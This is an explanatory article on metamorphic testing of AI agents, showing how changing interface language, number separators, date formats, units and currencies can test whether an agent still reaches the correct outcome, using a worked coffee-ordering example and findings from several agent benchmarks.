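# Testing AI agents by changing language, number formats, dates, units and currencies

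## What is changed and what is compared

Metamorphic testing finds software faults by running a program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs relate to each other as they should. To test how an AI agent handles different languages and regional formats, a tester gives it the same job twice, changing only the interface language or the way prices, dates and weights appear. The tester then works out what the second result should be and compares it with what the agent did.

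An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, and so can answer questions and follow instructions. To act, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a suite of tests for agents, the agents that book travel have four tools, which search for flights, hold a flight, confirm the booking and fetch the itinerary. Other agents operate an ordinary screen, clicking and typing as a person would. An agent's environment is everything it reads or changes during the task, including web pages, apps, files, databases and the responses that tools send back.

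Gupta defines a task as an instruction in plain language, a starting state of the environment, a set of tools, and a verifier. The verifier, or checker, is a program that takes the state of the environment before and after the agent's work and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a flight booking, the checker tests whether the reservation's status is "confirmed" and whether it has the right passenger. It ignores the steps the agent took and anything the agent wrote along the way.

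A locale is a set of regional conventions for language, numbers, dates, currency and units. Software identifies locales by short codes, such as en-GB for English in the United Kingdom and de-DE for German in Germany.

### The coffee order

Suppose an agent has to order at least 40 kg of coffee, delivered by 4 March 2027, from the cheapest suitable supplier. Supplier A charges 1,250 euros for 40 kg and delivers on 4 March. B charges 980 euros for 40 kg and delivers on 3 April. C charges 990 euros for 45 kg and delivers on 1 March. D charges 700 euros for 30 kg and also delivers on 1 March.

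The correct choice is C. B's coffee comes thirty days too late and D's lot is 10 kg short. That leaves A and C, and C costs 260 euros less than A.

C is the cheapest whether that means the lowest total or the lowest price per kilogram. It costs 22.00 euros per kilogram, against 23.33 for D, 24.50 for B and 31.25 for A. Buying two lots from D would not help, because they would cost 1,400 euros. A tester should check that a task has only one defensible answer before changing any format. Otherwise, an agent may give one answer in the first run and another in the second, and the difference will look like a failure to cope with the format.

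### When nobody knows the right answer

A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct software behaviour from incorrect behaviour. The checker for the coffee order is one, and it exists because a person can compare four offers by hand. Nobody will do that for several thousand offers that change by the hour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing in general, because judging outputs is harder than generating inputs.

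A tester can find a fault in a program without knowing the correct output. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that returns −0.5365 as the sine of 12. Few people could tell at a glance whether that is right, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so the tester can run the program on both 12 and π − 12. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

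The method takes its name from *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. Testers usually set aside the tests that a program passes, since they reveal no error. Chen and colleagues proposed assuming that the program is faulty anyway and building new tests from the passed ones to expose the fault.

One example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. If a tester swaps two of the equations, the solution must stay the same. If the tester swaps two columns of coefficients, the corresponding two numbers in the solution must also swap. The sample program has a small bug in the step that selects the next equation to work on. The program still returns the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3), for the original system of three equations. Checking that answer alone, even by substituting it into the equations, would not reveal the bug. When the tester swaps the second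 and third equations, the program reports that the system has no solution.

In some agent tests, the correct outcome stays the same when the format changes, and in others it changes by a known rule, as the solution does when two columns are swapped.

Relations need not be equations. Segura and colleagues point out that programmers had used identities to check numerical software before 1998, and that the new idea was to allow any type of relation. In their search engine example, adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", so the relation held.

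### The definition

Twenty years after the first report, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, defined a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the target function over two or more inputs and their outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use a form that is easier to apply:

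R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n at least 2.

Here f is the function that the program should compute, the x's are inputs, R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is a relation between the outputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy R_i, the correct outputs must satisfy R_o. For the sine, R_i is "the second input is π minus the first" and R_o is "the outputs are equal". The original input is called the source input, and the input that the tester constructs from it is called the follow-up input. For an agent, these correspond to the base run, in the original format, and the changed run, after the tester has altered the format, unit or language.

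"Necessary" means that the property follows from what the program is supposed to do. A violation therefore shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, even if the tester cannot tell which. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies learned by trial and error, warns that such relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, an agent that orders from the same wrong supplier in both runs satisfies "same supplier in both runs". In the terms of Barr and colleagues, such a check is complete, because it accepts every pair of correct runs, but not sound, because it also accepts some incorrect pairs.

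Where the right answer is available, the tester should use it. The metamorphic relation then gives the right answer for the changed run without extra work. It also helps find the cause of a failure, because if the agent succeeds in one format and fails in the other, the format is the first thing to check.

### Comparing outcomes instead of texts

Chen's equation solver always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that identical prompts can lead to different responses, sometimes even under settings that should remove the randomness, and that many tasks have several acceptable answers. A word-by-word comparison of two runs would therefore report many false failures. A single difference between two runs may also be due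 to chance, so testers have to repeat the runs.

Tests that reword text can also raise false alarms, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning a little, and then the answer may rightly change too. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer", and found violations in 18% of cases on average. These tests put single questions to a model, with no tools and no environment. When they examined 937 of the violations by hand, many were false alarms, and they attribute most of these to the method's general limits with natural language. Changing number formats avoids this problem, because 1,250.00 in British notation and 1.250,00 in German notation are the same amount by convention. Translating an interface is less safe, because a translator can alter the meaning of a label.

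For agents, Gupta compares the states in which they leave the environment instead of the text they produce. Gupta defines an action metamorphic relation as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the instruction and ψ specifies how the end states of the original and rewritten runs must relate. In most cases, ψ requires the checker to accept both end states or neither. The agent may call its tools in a different sequence or word its report differently, as long as the meeting is in the calendar or the order is in the database.

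Gupta's rewritings include changes of date format, but the experiments do not test these separately. The lighter of two levels combines them with synonyms and reordered constraints. The stronger level adds irrelevant information, mid-task corrections and paraphrases. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in 96.9% of episodes without rewriting and 88.1% at the stronger level, on only 20 tasks. It is unclear how much of that drop, if any, comes from date formats.

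Gupta's φ changes only the instruction, but an agent that orders coffee reads nearly all its figures from the environment, in the offers, the order form and the confirmation. A test of formats has to change those too, and the tester should record whether the instruction, the environment or both changed between runs.

### Quantities and their written forms

All of this depends on separating a quantity from its written form. The quantity is the underlying amount, moment or measure: a certain sum of money, a certain day, a certain weight of coffee. The written form is the string of characters that stands for it in a particular place. A tester can vary five things:

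- the interface language, so that a button labelled "Order" becomes "Bestellen";
- the separators in numbers, as in 1,250.00 and 1.250,00;
- the date format, as in 4 March 2027, 04.03.2027 and 2027-03-04;
- the unit, as in 40 kg and about 88.2 lb;
- the currency, as in euros and dollars.

Changing the language, number separators or date format leaves every quantity unchanged. Converting kilograms to pounds changes the number but not the weight. Converting euros to dollars preserves the value only at a particular exchange rate, which the tester has to fix in advance.

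Testers can take local formats from the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a database published by the Unicode Consortium. For each locale, it contains the decimal and grouping marks, the patterns for dates, times and currency amounts, and the local names of months, units and currencies. Much everyday software uses CLDR, so test pages that use it will look close to what people in that country see. The data changes between releases, so a careful tester records which release they used.

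Two international standards instead provide forms that do not vary by region. ISO 8601 covers dates and times and puts the year first, then the month and day, as in 2027-03-04. ISO 4217 assigns each currency a three-letter code, such as EUR for the euro and USD for the US dollar, and lists how many decimal places the currency normally has. It does not specify how to punctuate the amount. Both suit the standard stored form, which is the single convention the environment uses to store a value, however it displays that value.

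With these pieces the coffee order has a base run and a changed run. The stored values are the same in both.

| Supplier | Standard stored form | Base run (en-GB) | Changed run (de-DE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | EUR 1250.00; 40 kg; 2027-03-04 | €1,250.00; 40 kg; 4 March 2027 | 1.250,00 €; 40 kg; 04.03.2027 |
| B | EUR 980.00; 40 kg; 2027-04-03 | €980.00; 40 kg; 3 April 2027 | 980,00 €; 40 kg; 03.04.2027 |
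| C | EUR 990.00; 45 kg; 2027-03-01 | €990.00; 45 kg; 1 March 2027 | 990,00 €; 45 kg; 01.03.2027 |
| D | EUR 700.00; 30 kg; 2027-03-01 | €700.00; 30 kg; 1 March 2027 | 700,00 €; 30 kg; 01.03.2027 |

In the German column, supplier B still delivers thirty days late, D still offers 10 kg too little, and C still costs 260 euros less than A. None of these reasons for choosing C depends on a comma, a full stop or the name of a month, so an agent that orders from C in the base run should also order from C in the changed run.

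## Deciding what the correct outcome becomes

Switching to German formats did not change the correct supplier in the coffee order. Other changes alter the correct outcome by an amount the tester can calculate. If the changed order form takes weights in pounds, the correct entry for C's 45 kg is about 99.2, and an agent that enters 45 orders less than half the intended amount.

One rule covers both cases. Let E be the environment of the base run, r the rewriting that turns it into the environment of the changed run, and correct(E) the outcome that a faultless agent would reach in E. The tester needs a conversion of outcomes, c, such that

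correct(r(E)) = c(correct(E)).

For the form in pounds, c divides the weight by 0.45359237 and leaves the supplier, price and date unchanged, so this is a converted-outcome relation. For the German formats, c changes nothing, so the rule reduces to the unchanged-outcome relation, in which both runs should end the same way. A tester who doesn't know the correct outcome of the base run can apply c to what the agent did in that run and compare the result with what the agent did in the changed run.

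*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines robustness only for cases where the correct outcome stays the same. An agent passes if its solutions to the original and rewritten problems mean the same thing. Seven of the paper's eight rewritings preserve the problem's meaning, and the eighth deliberately changes it as a control. A format test also needs a control, because an agent that always orders from C would pass every test described so far. In the coffee order, the tester could lower B's price to 800 euros and bring its delivery forward to 3 March. B is then the cheapest in total and per kilogram, so an agent that still orders from C fails.

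Sometimes c has to do more than multiply. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tests models that approximate calculations for electricity grids. If the tester splits one grid component into two, the correct output gets longer, and the conversion has to add the parts together before the comparison. Similarly, if the changed shop sells C's coffee in three bags of 15 kg, the order has three lines, and c must add them up.

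### Records, form fields and replies

A single order leaves several outputs, and each needs its own c.

The stored record is the simplest outcome to decide. If the environment stores values in a standard form, the record should contain supplier C, EUR 990.00, 45 kg and 2027-03-01 in both runs, whatever the page displays. If the agent writes into a spreadsheet that keeps text exactly as typed, the record should follow the local convention instead.

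The correct text to type into a form changes with the number format. If a form asks for the agreed price, the correct entry is 990.00 on the British page and 990,00 on the German one, although both forms should store the same amount. The tester can check either that the stored amounts match or that the text typed in each run is correct for its page. Requiring the same text in both runs would fail an agent that adapted correctly.

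The reply should follow the user's conventions. Someone who wrote in British English should be told that the coffee costs €990.00 and arrives on 1 March 2027, even if the agent bought it on a German site. If r changes only the environment, the reply stays the same. If r also translates the instruction into German, the reply should give the price as 990,00 €. If the agent copies 01.03.2027 from the site into a message to an American, the user may expect the coffee on 3 January, even though the stored order is correct.

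### Strings with two readings

Some strings have two correct readings, so the tester has to decide in advance which answers to accept. Suppose C has sold out, each customer may buy only one lot, and the page gives A's delivery date as 04/03/2027 and B's as 03/04/2027. If the day comes first, A delivers on 4 March and B on 3 April, so the agent should order from A. If the month comes first, the dates swap and the agent should order from B.

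Tests that ask a model single questions often accept either reading. The grading instructions for DateAugBench, the set of date questions in *Date Fragments* (2025), list every valid interpretation of an ambiguous date and accept any of them. For the question of which date falls 60 days after 05/01/1225, that rule would accept both 6 March and 30 June. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule. This is fair for a calendar question, since the model cannot know what the questioner meant, but too lenient for an order. A checker that accepts both A and B would pass an agent that guessed, even if the guess was wrong and the coffee would arrive thirty days late.

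An agent can often look for evidence of the date format instead of guessing. Another date on the page may have a day above 12, as in 25/03/2027, or the supplier's page may spell out the month. The tester should deliberately include or remove such evidence. If it is present, only the reading of the date that it supports passes.

Without evidence, the agent should ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which evaluates how models deal with ambiguous requests, includes a prompt with sensible rules for asking. The model should ask only about genuine ambiguities, put all its questions into one turn and accept the answers as final. Two other rules can conflict, since the model should not assume the most familiar reading but should apply well-established conventions without asking. If a delivery date appears on a site marked as German, the agent should read the day first, and a question would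 waste the user's time. If the page's origin is unknown, the agent has no convention to apply and should ask.

A test can cover both cases with two versions of the same task. In the version without evidence, the agent passes if it asks before ordering. The tester then gives a fixed answer, such as "the day comes first", and only A is correct after that. If nobody is available to answer, the agent passes by stopping and explaining why. In the version with evidence, asking about the date counts against the agent.

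If C is back in stock, the agent can also order C safely. C's date, 01/03/2027, means either 1 March or 3 January, and both are early enough. However, if the month comes first, B is also on time and costs 10 euros less than C in total. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to accept a safe order that may cost 10 euros more than necessary.

### When the relation fails

Rounding is the most common way for a careful format change to alter the task by accident. Suppose again that C has sold out and each customer may buy one lot, but now the dates are clear. A is the only supplier with enough coffee in time. Its 40 kg lot is 88.18 lb. If the changed page rounds this to 88 lb, the offer becomes 39.92 kg, just under the 40 kg the user asked for. An agent that converts accurately will find no suitable supplier and will look as if it mishandled the pounds.

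*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) avoids this by allowing only exact rewritings. The benchmark contains 3,600 arithmetic word problems and restates their quantities in other forms. A decimal becomes a fraction only if no rounding is necessary, and lengths and volumes are converted only into smaller units with an exact factor, such as metres into centimetres. Real shops round values, so a tester who simulates a shop has to check instead that rounding doesn't move any value to the wrong side of a limit.

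Currencies have no permanent factor at all, so for them the relation holds only at the exchange rate that the tester has fixed.

The relation also fails if changing the locale changes the goods or rules. Germany taxes roasted coffee by weight and the United Kingdom does not, so a shop that switches its tax rules along with its number format will charge a different total. The electricity grid study similarly treats a rewritten description of a grid as the same problem, but a grid with a power line out of service as a new one.

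A program can check for these failures, which are easy to miss by eye. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) tests models that imitate optimisation software. Before judging a model, it solves both the original and the changed problem with a trusted solver and confirms that the two solutions relate as expected. This check would come between changing the input and running the system in Zheng and colleagues' sequence for a metamorphic test.

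For the coffee order, the trusted solver is a few lines of code that discard late and undersized offers and pick the cheapest of the rest. It has to use the values shown on the page. If it uses the stored 40 kg instead, its answer won't account for the page showing 88 lb.

The table sets out which relation applies and what to confirm before using it.

| What the tester changes | Output | Correct outcome in the changed run | Confirm first |
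|---|---|---|---|
| Language, separators or date format of the environment | Stored record | Unchanged | The environment keeps a standard stored form |
| The same | Text typed into a field | Converted to the field's convention: 990.00 becomes 990,00 | The agent can find out which convention the field expects |
| The same | Reply to the user | Unchanged | The instruction is identical in both runs |
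| Language or format of the instruction | Reply to the user | Converted to the user's convention | The translation keeps every limit and condition |
| Unit on display only | Stored record | Unchanged | Rounding moves no value across a limit |
| Unit in which the environment stores weights | Stored record | Converted by a fixed factor: 45 kg becomes 99.208 lb | The checker allows for rounding |
| Currency | Stored amount | Converted at a fixed rate | The rate is part of the test, and every price uses it |
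| A format that leaves two readings open | Order | Any outcome on a list drawn up in advance | No evidence elsewhere settles the reading |
| Goods, taxes or delivery terms | Any | No relation: solve the new task separately | |

### Comparing final states

The checker also needs a definition of "the same outcome". Gupta's ReliabilityBench defines it with ψ, a function from states to states that relates the end states of the two runs. ψ could allow for a converted outcome, for example by turning kilograms into pounds. In most cases, though, Gupta has ψ leave the state unchanged and writes the relation as v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0), where v is the checker, S_0 is the starting state, and S_f and S'_f are the final states of the two runs.

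This equation compares two verdicts, which is looser than comparing two states. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger called Bob. The two flights cost 300 and 500. The checker tests only the reservation on the cheaper flight, so an agent that booked both would also pass.

Format errors can cause this kind of surplus. An agent might type 990.00 into a German form, notice a wrong total on the confirmation page and submit a second, corrected order. A checker that looks only for a correct order from C would accept the result. A stricter checker compares the complete list of orders, applying c where necessary, and detects the extra order.

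The equation also holds if both runs give the same wrong answer. This hardly mattered in Atta-Duncan's word problems, where the models gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem in at most 0.3% of cases. But the coffee order has only three wrong suppliers, far fewer than the possible wrong answers to a word problem, so two runs can easily choose the same one. The tester should therefore report how often both runs were correct as well as how often they agreed.

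Gupta's list of rewritings also includes relative dates, such as "tomorrow" in place of 2024-01-15. The two versions mean the same thing only if the environment's clock reads 14 January 2024, so the tester has to set the clock to that date in both runs.

### What programming theory guarantees about units

For ordinary programs, the rule for unit changes can be proved as a theorem. *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997) studies a small programming language in which every number has a type that includes its unit. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it tries to add or compare numbers with different units. A program that passes this check is called well-typed.

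Kennedy proved that well-typed programs behave the same whatever units one uses. Take a function that accepts a number in any unit u and returns a number in u squared, as a function for the area of a square does. If the input grows by a factor k, the output must grow by k². In general, for a function e whose result has the unit uⁿ,

e(k · x) = kⁿ · e(x).

This is the rule from the start of the section, with r as multiplication by k and c as multiplication by kⁿ. The tester can work out this rule from the function's type without looking at the code. A yes-or-no result has no unit, so c leaves it unchanged. A well-typed function that checks whether an offer contains enough coffee must therefore give the same answer in pounds as in kilograms, provided the offered and required weights are both converted.

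The proof depends on the language not letting a programmer compare a weight with a bare 40. Apart from zero, a plain number has no unit, so the programmer has to write 40 times one kilogram. Without that restriction, the guarantee no longer holds. If the offers change to pounds and the limit remains a bare 40, D's 30 kg lot becomes 66.1 and passes, and at 700 euros it is also the cheapest.

Kennedy's language has no operation for converting between units, and real orders often need one. Allen (2026) adds one in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* and works out how much of the guarantee still holds. It holds in full for programs that neither convert units nor name a particular unit as a constant. For programs that convert, it holds only if all units of the same kind scale by the same factor.

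In Allen's example, a program converts a length from metres to feet. If someone doubles the declared size of the metre and the numbers stored in metres but leaves the foot unchanged, the input and the conversion factor both double, so the answer is four times as large. It should not have changed, because it is in feet. If the foot doubles too, the factor stays the same and the answer doubles, as its type predicts. Allen proves that the condition that both units scale together cannot be weakened, because any other rescaling breaks some conversion of a nonzero value.

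A conversion also makes the answer depend on a factor that someone declared. Allen's checker compares the declarations with each other. If a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 metres, a yard must be 0.9144 metres, so the checker rejects a mistyped 0.9. A second procedure tries to show that a wrong factor in a program's conversions could not change the answer. It can do this for a length converted from metres to feet and back, because any error cancels out, but not for a one-way conversion. The theory does not cover temperature scales or timestamps, because their zero points differ and multiplication alone does not convert them.

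The same distinction is useful in an agent test. If the tester changes the instruction and all the offers to pounds, the agent can choose a supplier without converting anything. If only the offers change, the agent has to convert, and a wrong conversion factor can make the order wrong. Running both versions shows whether the agent struggles with pounds in general or with converting them.

### Why a language model has no such guarantee

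Both theorems concern programs that a type checker has approved. A language model receives "40" and "kg" as neighbouring strings of text, and nothing prevents it from using the number without the unit. In an example from Atta-Duncan, Mistral Small 4, an open model, was asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. It correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. Kennedy's type checker would have rejected the last step because that step uses a number of centimetres as a number of metres.

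On 1,000 problems, the model answered 98.0% correctly in the original units and 69.9% when the quantities were given in smaller units. Of the 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly ten, a hundred or a thousand. The other four systems in the study scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the converted problems. All the problems were single questions, answered without tools. The large gap between systems suggests that a tester has to measure each model separately.

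Models may compare quantities without converting their units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven small and medium-sized open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. The researchers then tried to predict which of two metric lengths one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, would prefer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% of the variation in its preferences, against 69% for the true difference in size. For close comparisons the figures were 76% and 2%, partly because the true difference hardly varies among them. But when the researchers altered the model's internal representations of the two cues, its answers also shifted accordingly.

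These experiments do not cover larger models that write out their working, and those models may convert units correctly. The results still suggest which cases to test. An offer of 87 lb against a minimum of 40 kg will reveal more than an offer of 20 lb, because 87 lb is only about half a kilogram short and 87 is larger than 40, which could lead an agent to accept the offer.

An agent can also pass the arithmetic to a program that tracks units, and Kennedy's and Allen's results then apply to that step. The agent still has to read the number from the page and give the program the correct unit. If it wrongly enters 88 as kilograms, the program will calculate with 88 kilograms.

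## Building the changed environment and a checker that can read it

To run the coffee order in German formats, a tester needs a shop that displays those formats and a checker that still grades the order correctly. A fault in the shop or the checker can look like a mistake by the agent, so the tester has to test both before testing the agent.

### Where a convention can enter

An agent meets written quantities in six places, and a tester can change the convention in each of them:

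- the user's request, as in "by 04.03.2027" instead of "by 4 March 2027";
- the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and what input it takes, as in "price in euros, for example 1.000,00";
- the tool responses, such as a list of offers or an error message;
- the rendered interface, meaning the page or screen with its labels and form fields;
- files, such as a supplier's price list;
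- the parser that accepts the agent's input, which is the code that turns a typed "990,00" into a stored amount.

The parser is easy to forget because it isn't visible on the page. If the page switches to German formats but the parser still expects British ones, an agent that correctly types 990,00 may get an error message. If the parser ignores commas, the shop will record a price of 99,000 euros.

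*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven multilingual agent tests, including its own, by whether they adapt the prompts, the task inputs, the tool descriptions and the content of the environment. Only SEATauBench and BabelArena adapt all four. MAPS and MLCL translate the task inputs and leave the rest in the original language, so a MAPS score mostly measures how agents handle a non-English request in an English environment.

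If six places can each use the original or the changed format, there are 64 combinations. Eight runs are enough to start with: one with no changes, six that each change one place, and one that changes everything. If the agent fails only when the offers change, it probably misread the offers. If the tester changes everything at once, any of the changes could have caused a failure.

A complete change can also make the task easier, for example when the request and all the offers are changed to pounds. If the offers and the order form both use German formats, the agent can copy "990,00" from one to the other without understanding it.

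If the parser changes, something the agent can see, such as a label or an example beside the field, has to show the new format. Otherwise even a faultless agent could only guess.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026, not the Chen who introduced metamorphic testing) translated four kinds of text in τ-bench from English into Chinese, one at a time. In this benchmark, an agent serves a customer by looking up and changing records in a database, and a language model plays the customer. The translated texts were the customer's messages, the policy that the agent must follow, the tool descriptions and the error messages. The database stayed in English throughout. So did any value that a tool accepts in only one spelling, because a tool that rejected a translated word would make the agent fail for a reason unrelated to reading Chinese.

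A program checked every version before it entered the experiment. Each translated text had to match the project's single set of translations byte for byte, and each untranslated text had to be the English original. A format test needs the same check. If someone rewords a tool description while changing its example price, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the price change.

Translation also changes length. In characters, the Chinese policy was 36% as long as the English one and the error messages 30%. Chen therefore built another version that padded the Chinese material with redundant text to match the English length. Chen counted a conversation as stalled if the agent gave at least five almost empty replies in a row without using a tool. The padding changed the share of stalled conversations by less than half a percentage point, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Because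 all the texts were padded together, this result is weaker evidence about the effect of any single text's length.

The effects of translating each text separately did not sum to the effect of translating all three. One agent had 1,080 conversations in each version. In the all-English version, 9.8% of them stalled, compared with 0.65% with only the tool descriptions in Chinese, 2.6% with only the policy, 4.5% with only the error messages and 1.8% with all three. A test of only the full translation would not have shown that translating the tool descriptions alone did better. Chen doesn't rank the three texts, because the English and fully translated versions ran at least a day before the others and the models may have changed in between.

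An effect measured in one environment may disappear or reverse in another. In τ-bench's retail tasks, switching the customer's language from English to Chinese raised the share of stalled conversations from 6.5% to 13.2%, but in its airline tasks the same switch lowered the share from 9.7% to 4.3%. A tester should therefore try at least two environments before drawing a general conclusion.

### A wrapper between the agent and the environment

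The simplest way to change what an agent sees without rebuilding the environment is to put a program, called a wrapper, between them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built one for AgentBench and AgentGym, two collections of environments for testing agents. They wanted to know whether agents trained on recordings of successful runs understood their tools or had memorised the names. Their wrapper renames actions. In one setting, "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press", and in a harsher one every action gets a meaningless code such as z1. The wrapper doesn't alter numbers, dates or units, but the same design works for them.

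For the coffee order, with the whole shop in German formats, it would work like this:

1. The environment returns supplier C's offer in the standard stored form: EUR 990.00, 45 kg, 2027-03-01.
2. The wrapper rewrites the offer as 990,00 €, 45 kg, 01.03.2027 and passes it to the agent. It does the same to the examples in the tool descriptions.
3. The agent orders from C and enters 990,00 and 01.03.2027.
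4. The wrapper converts the entries to 990.00 and 2027-03-01 and passes them to the environment.
5. The environment stores the order exactly as it would in the base run, and the checker reads it there.

The checker doesn't have to parse German formats, since it reads only stored values. Gu and colleagues' wrapper also has a single on/off switch, so the base and changed runs use the same environment. A separate German copy of the shop could have its own faults.

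Changing numbers takes more care than changing names. A program can rename actions from a fixed list, but one that swaps every comma and full stop would also damage web addresses, version numbers and product codes. The wrapper should therefore work on fields whose type it knows, and format the price before the shop turns the offer into running text. Free text, such as a supplier's note that "orders over 1,000.00 ship free", has to be edited by hand or built from a template with the amount as a separate field.

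The tester also has to decide what happens when the agent types a British number into the German form. In the main experiments of Gu and colleagues, the wrapper rejects an old action name with an error, so the agent can't fall back on it. The equivalent here is to reject 990.00, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. A real shop's parser may instead treat the full stop as a grouping mark and store 99,000 euros without showing an error. A wrapper that accepts 990.00 as 990 euros would hide the mistake. The best choice is to copy the behaviour of the software the agent will use in practice, and to save the typed text next to the converted value.

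Rewriting the environment can expose habits that an ordinary test misses. In WebShop, a simulated online shop in AgentBench, AgentLM-14b, which was trained on recorded runs, scored 61.2 out of 100 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with codes. GPT-3.5, without that training, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with codes. In one recorded AgentGym case, a trained agent kept sending "click" even after the environment had replied that it should use "press". An agent trained on English-language shops might similarly keep typing 990.00 into a German form, although these experiments did not test that.

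In the same results, GPT-5-mini, also without the special training, scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with codes. The codes may simply have made that shop harder to use. A tester should therefore run several agents, and add a run in which the wrapper rewrites British formats as British formats. If the score drops in that run, the wrapper itself is causing the drop.

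### Browser and phone settings

An agent that works on a screen can get its formats from the browser or the operating system. Playwright, a widely used browser-testing library, lets the tester choose a locale for each browser session. According to its documentation, this affects the language the browser reports to the page, the language it requests from the server, and the rules for formatting numbers and dates. The tester can open the same online shop once as en-GB and once as de-DE. Playwright has a separate setting for the time zone, which should stay the same in both runs, because a delivery time stored as midnight in London falls on the previous day in New York.

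One locale setting can therefore change several things at once. A shop that picks its language from the browser's request will translate its buttons and change its separators. To change only the separators, the tester can try en-DE, the CLDR locale for English in Germany, which combines English words with German separators, or use a shop with its own format menu.

The setting may also have no effect, either because the server has already written "€1,250.00" into the page or because the page's code always uses British formatting. Built-in date fields show the date in a local format but always pass it to the page in the form 2027-03-01, so the text on the screen and the submitted value differ even when everything works.

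On Android phones, the tester can change the language of the whole device or, since Android 13, of a single app. Android 14 added regional preferences for temperature units, the first day of the week and the numbering system. Android's documentation warns developers not to use the phone's locale for text that another program will read. An app that does so anyway may send "990,00" to a server that expects "990.00", and the order will fail even though the agent made no mistake.

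Android also has artificial locales for finding such faults. One of them, en-XA, adds accents to the app's English text and makes it longer. A label that still appears in plain English is written directly into the code, so it will stay in English under a German setting too.

### Checkers that give the wrong verdict

The largest error Chen found was in the checking and was unrelated to Chinese. τ-bench's checker compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution would produce. To produce that one, it resets the agent's database and runs the reference solution on it, but it never restores the agent's version. The first result is correct. However, Chen's own software ran the checker again after the conversation had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

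Across 4,320 conversations, the recorded success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed every saved tool call on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered the four agents' rates by between 24.0 and 33.6 points, and the agent that had ranked first fell to third. A checker fault like this would be especially hard to notice in a metamorphic test, because a checker that passes nearly every run will also report that nearly every base run and changed run agree.

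τ-bench's checker also searches the agent's reply for required pieces of text, and this part does depend on conventions. If it looks for "990.00", it will fail a correct reply that gives the price as 990,00 €.

A scorer can also misread numbers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and tested them on single questions, without tools. Greek uses the full stop to group thousands and the comma as the decimal mark. The scorer removed every comma and read the rest as an English number. It therefore read 114.200, which is 114,200 in English notation, as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It also read 3,5 (three and a half) as 35, so it would accept that wrong answer if the right one were 35.

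Six of one model's answers to the mathematics questions used the Greek grouping mark, and the scorer marked five of them wrong although they were correct. The error affected 0.45% of the 1,100 answers, too few to change any conclusion in the study. The researchers noticed the fault only when they reread the code to use it as a reward in further training, where the fault would have penalised the model for writing numbers the Greek way.

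The same scorer would do more damage to the coffee order, because nearly every task-relevant amount is a price:

| Price on the page | Amount it stands for | Amount the scorer would read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250.00 (British, supplier A) | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 990.00 (British, supplier C) | 990 | 990 |
| 1.250,00 (German, supplier A) | 1,250 | 1.25 |
| 990,00 (German, supplier C) | 990 | 99,000 |

A checker that worked out the cheapest suitable supplier from the German page would choose A, at 1.25 euros, and fail every agent that correctly ordered from C, even though the same checker would work on the British page.

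The solution is to give the parser each field's convention, which the tester has set, along with the text. Without the convention, the parser can't tell whether 1.250 means one and a quarter or one thousand two hundred and fifty. Ignoring punctuation would cause other errors. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) ignores spaces, capitalization and punctuation when comparing answers. Applied to numbers, that rule would correctly treat 1.250,00 and 1,250.00 as equal, but it would also treat 3,5 and 35 as equal.

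### When translation breaks the task

Kim and colleagues examined what happens when a machine translates both the questions and the expected answers. The MAPS project had machine-translated GAIA, a set of questions with short, fixed answers for agents that search the web and read files. One question asks for a three-letter Olympic country code, and the answer is CUB, for Cuba. The Arabic version gave the expected answer as the Arabic word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered CUB was marked wrong.

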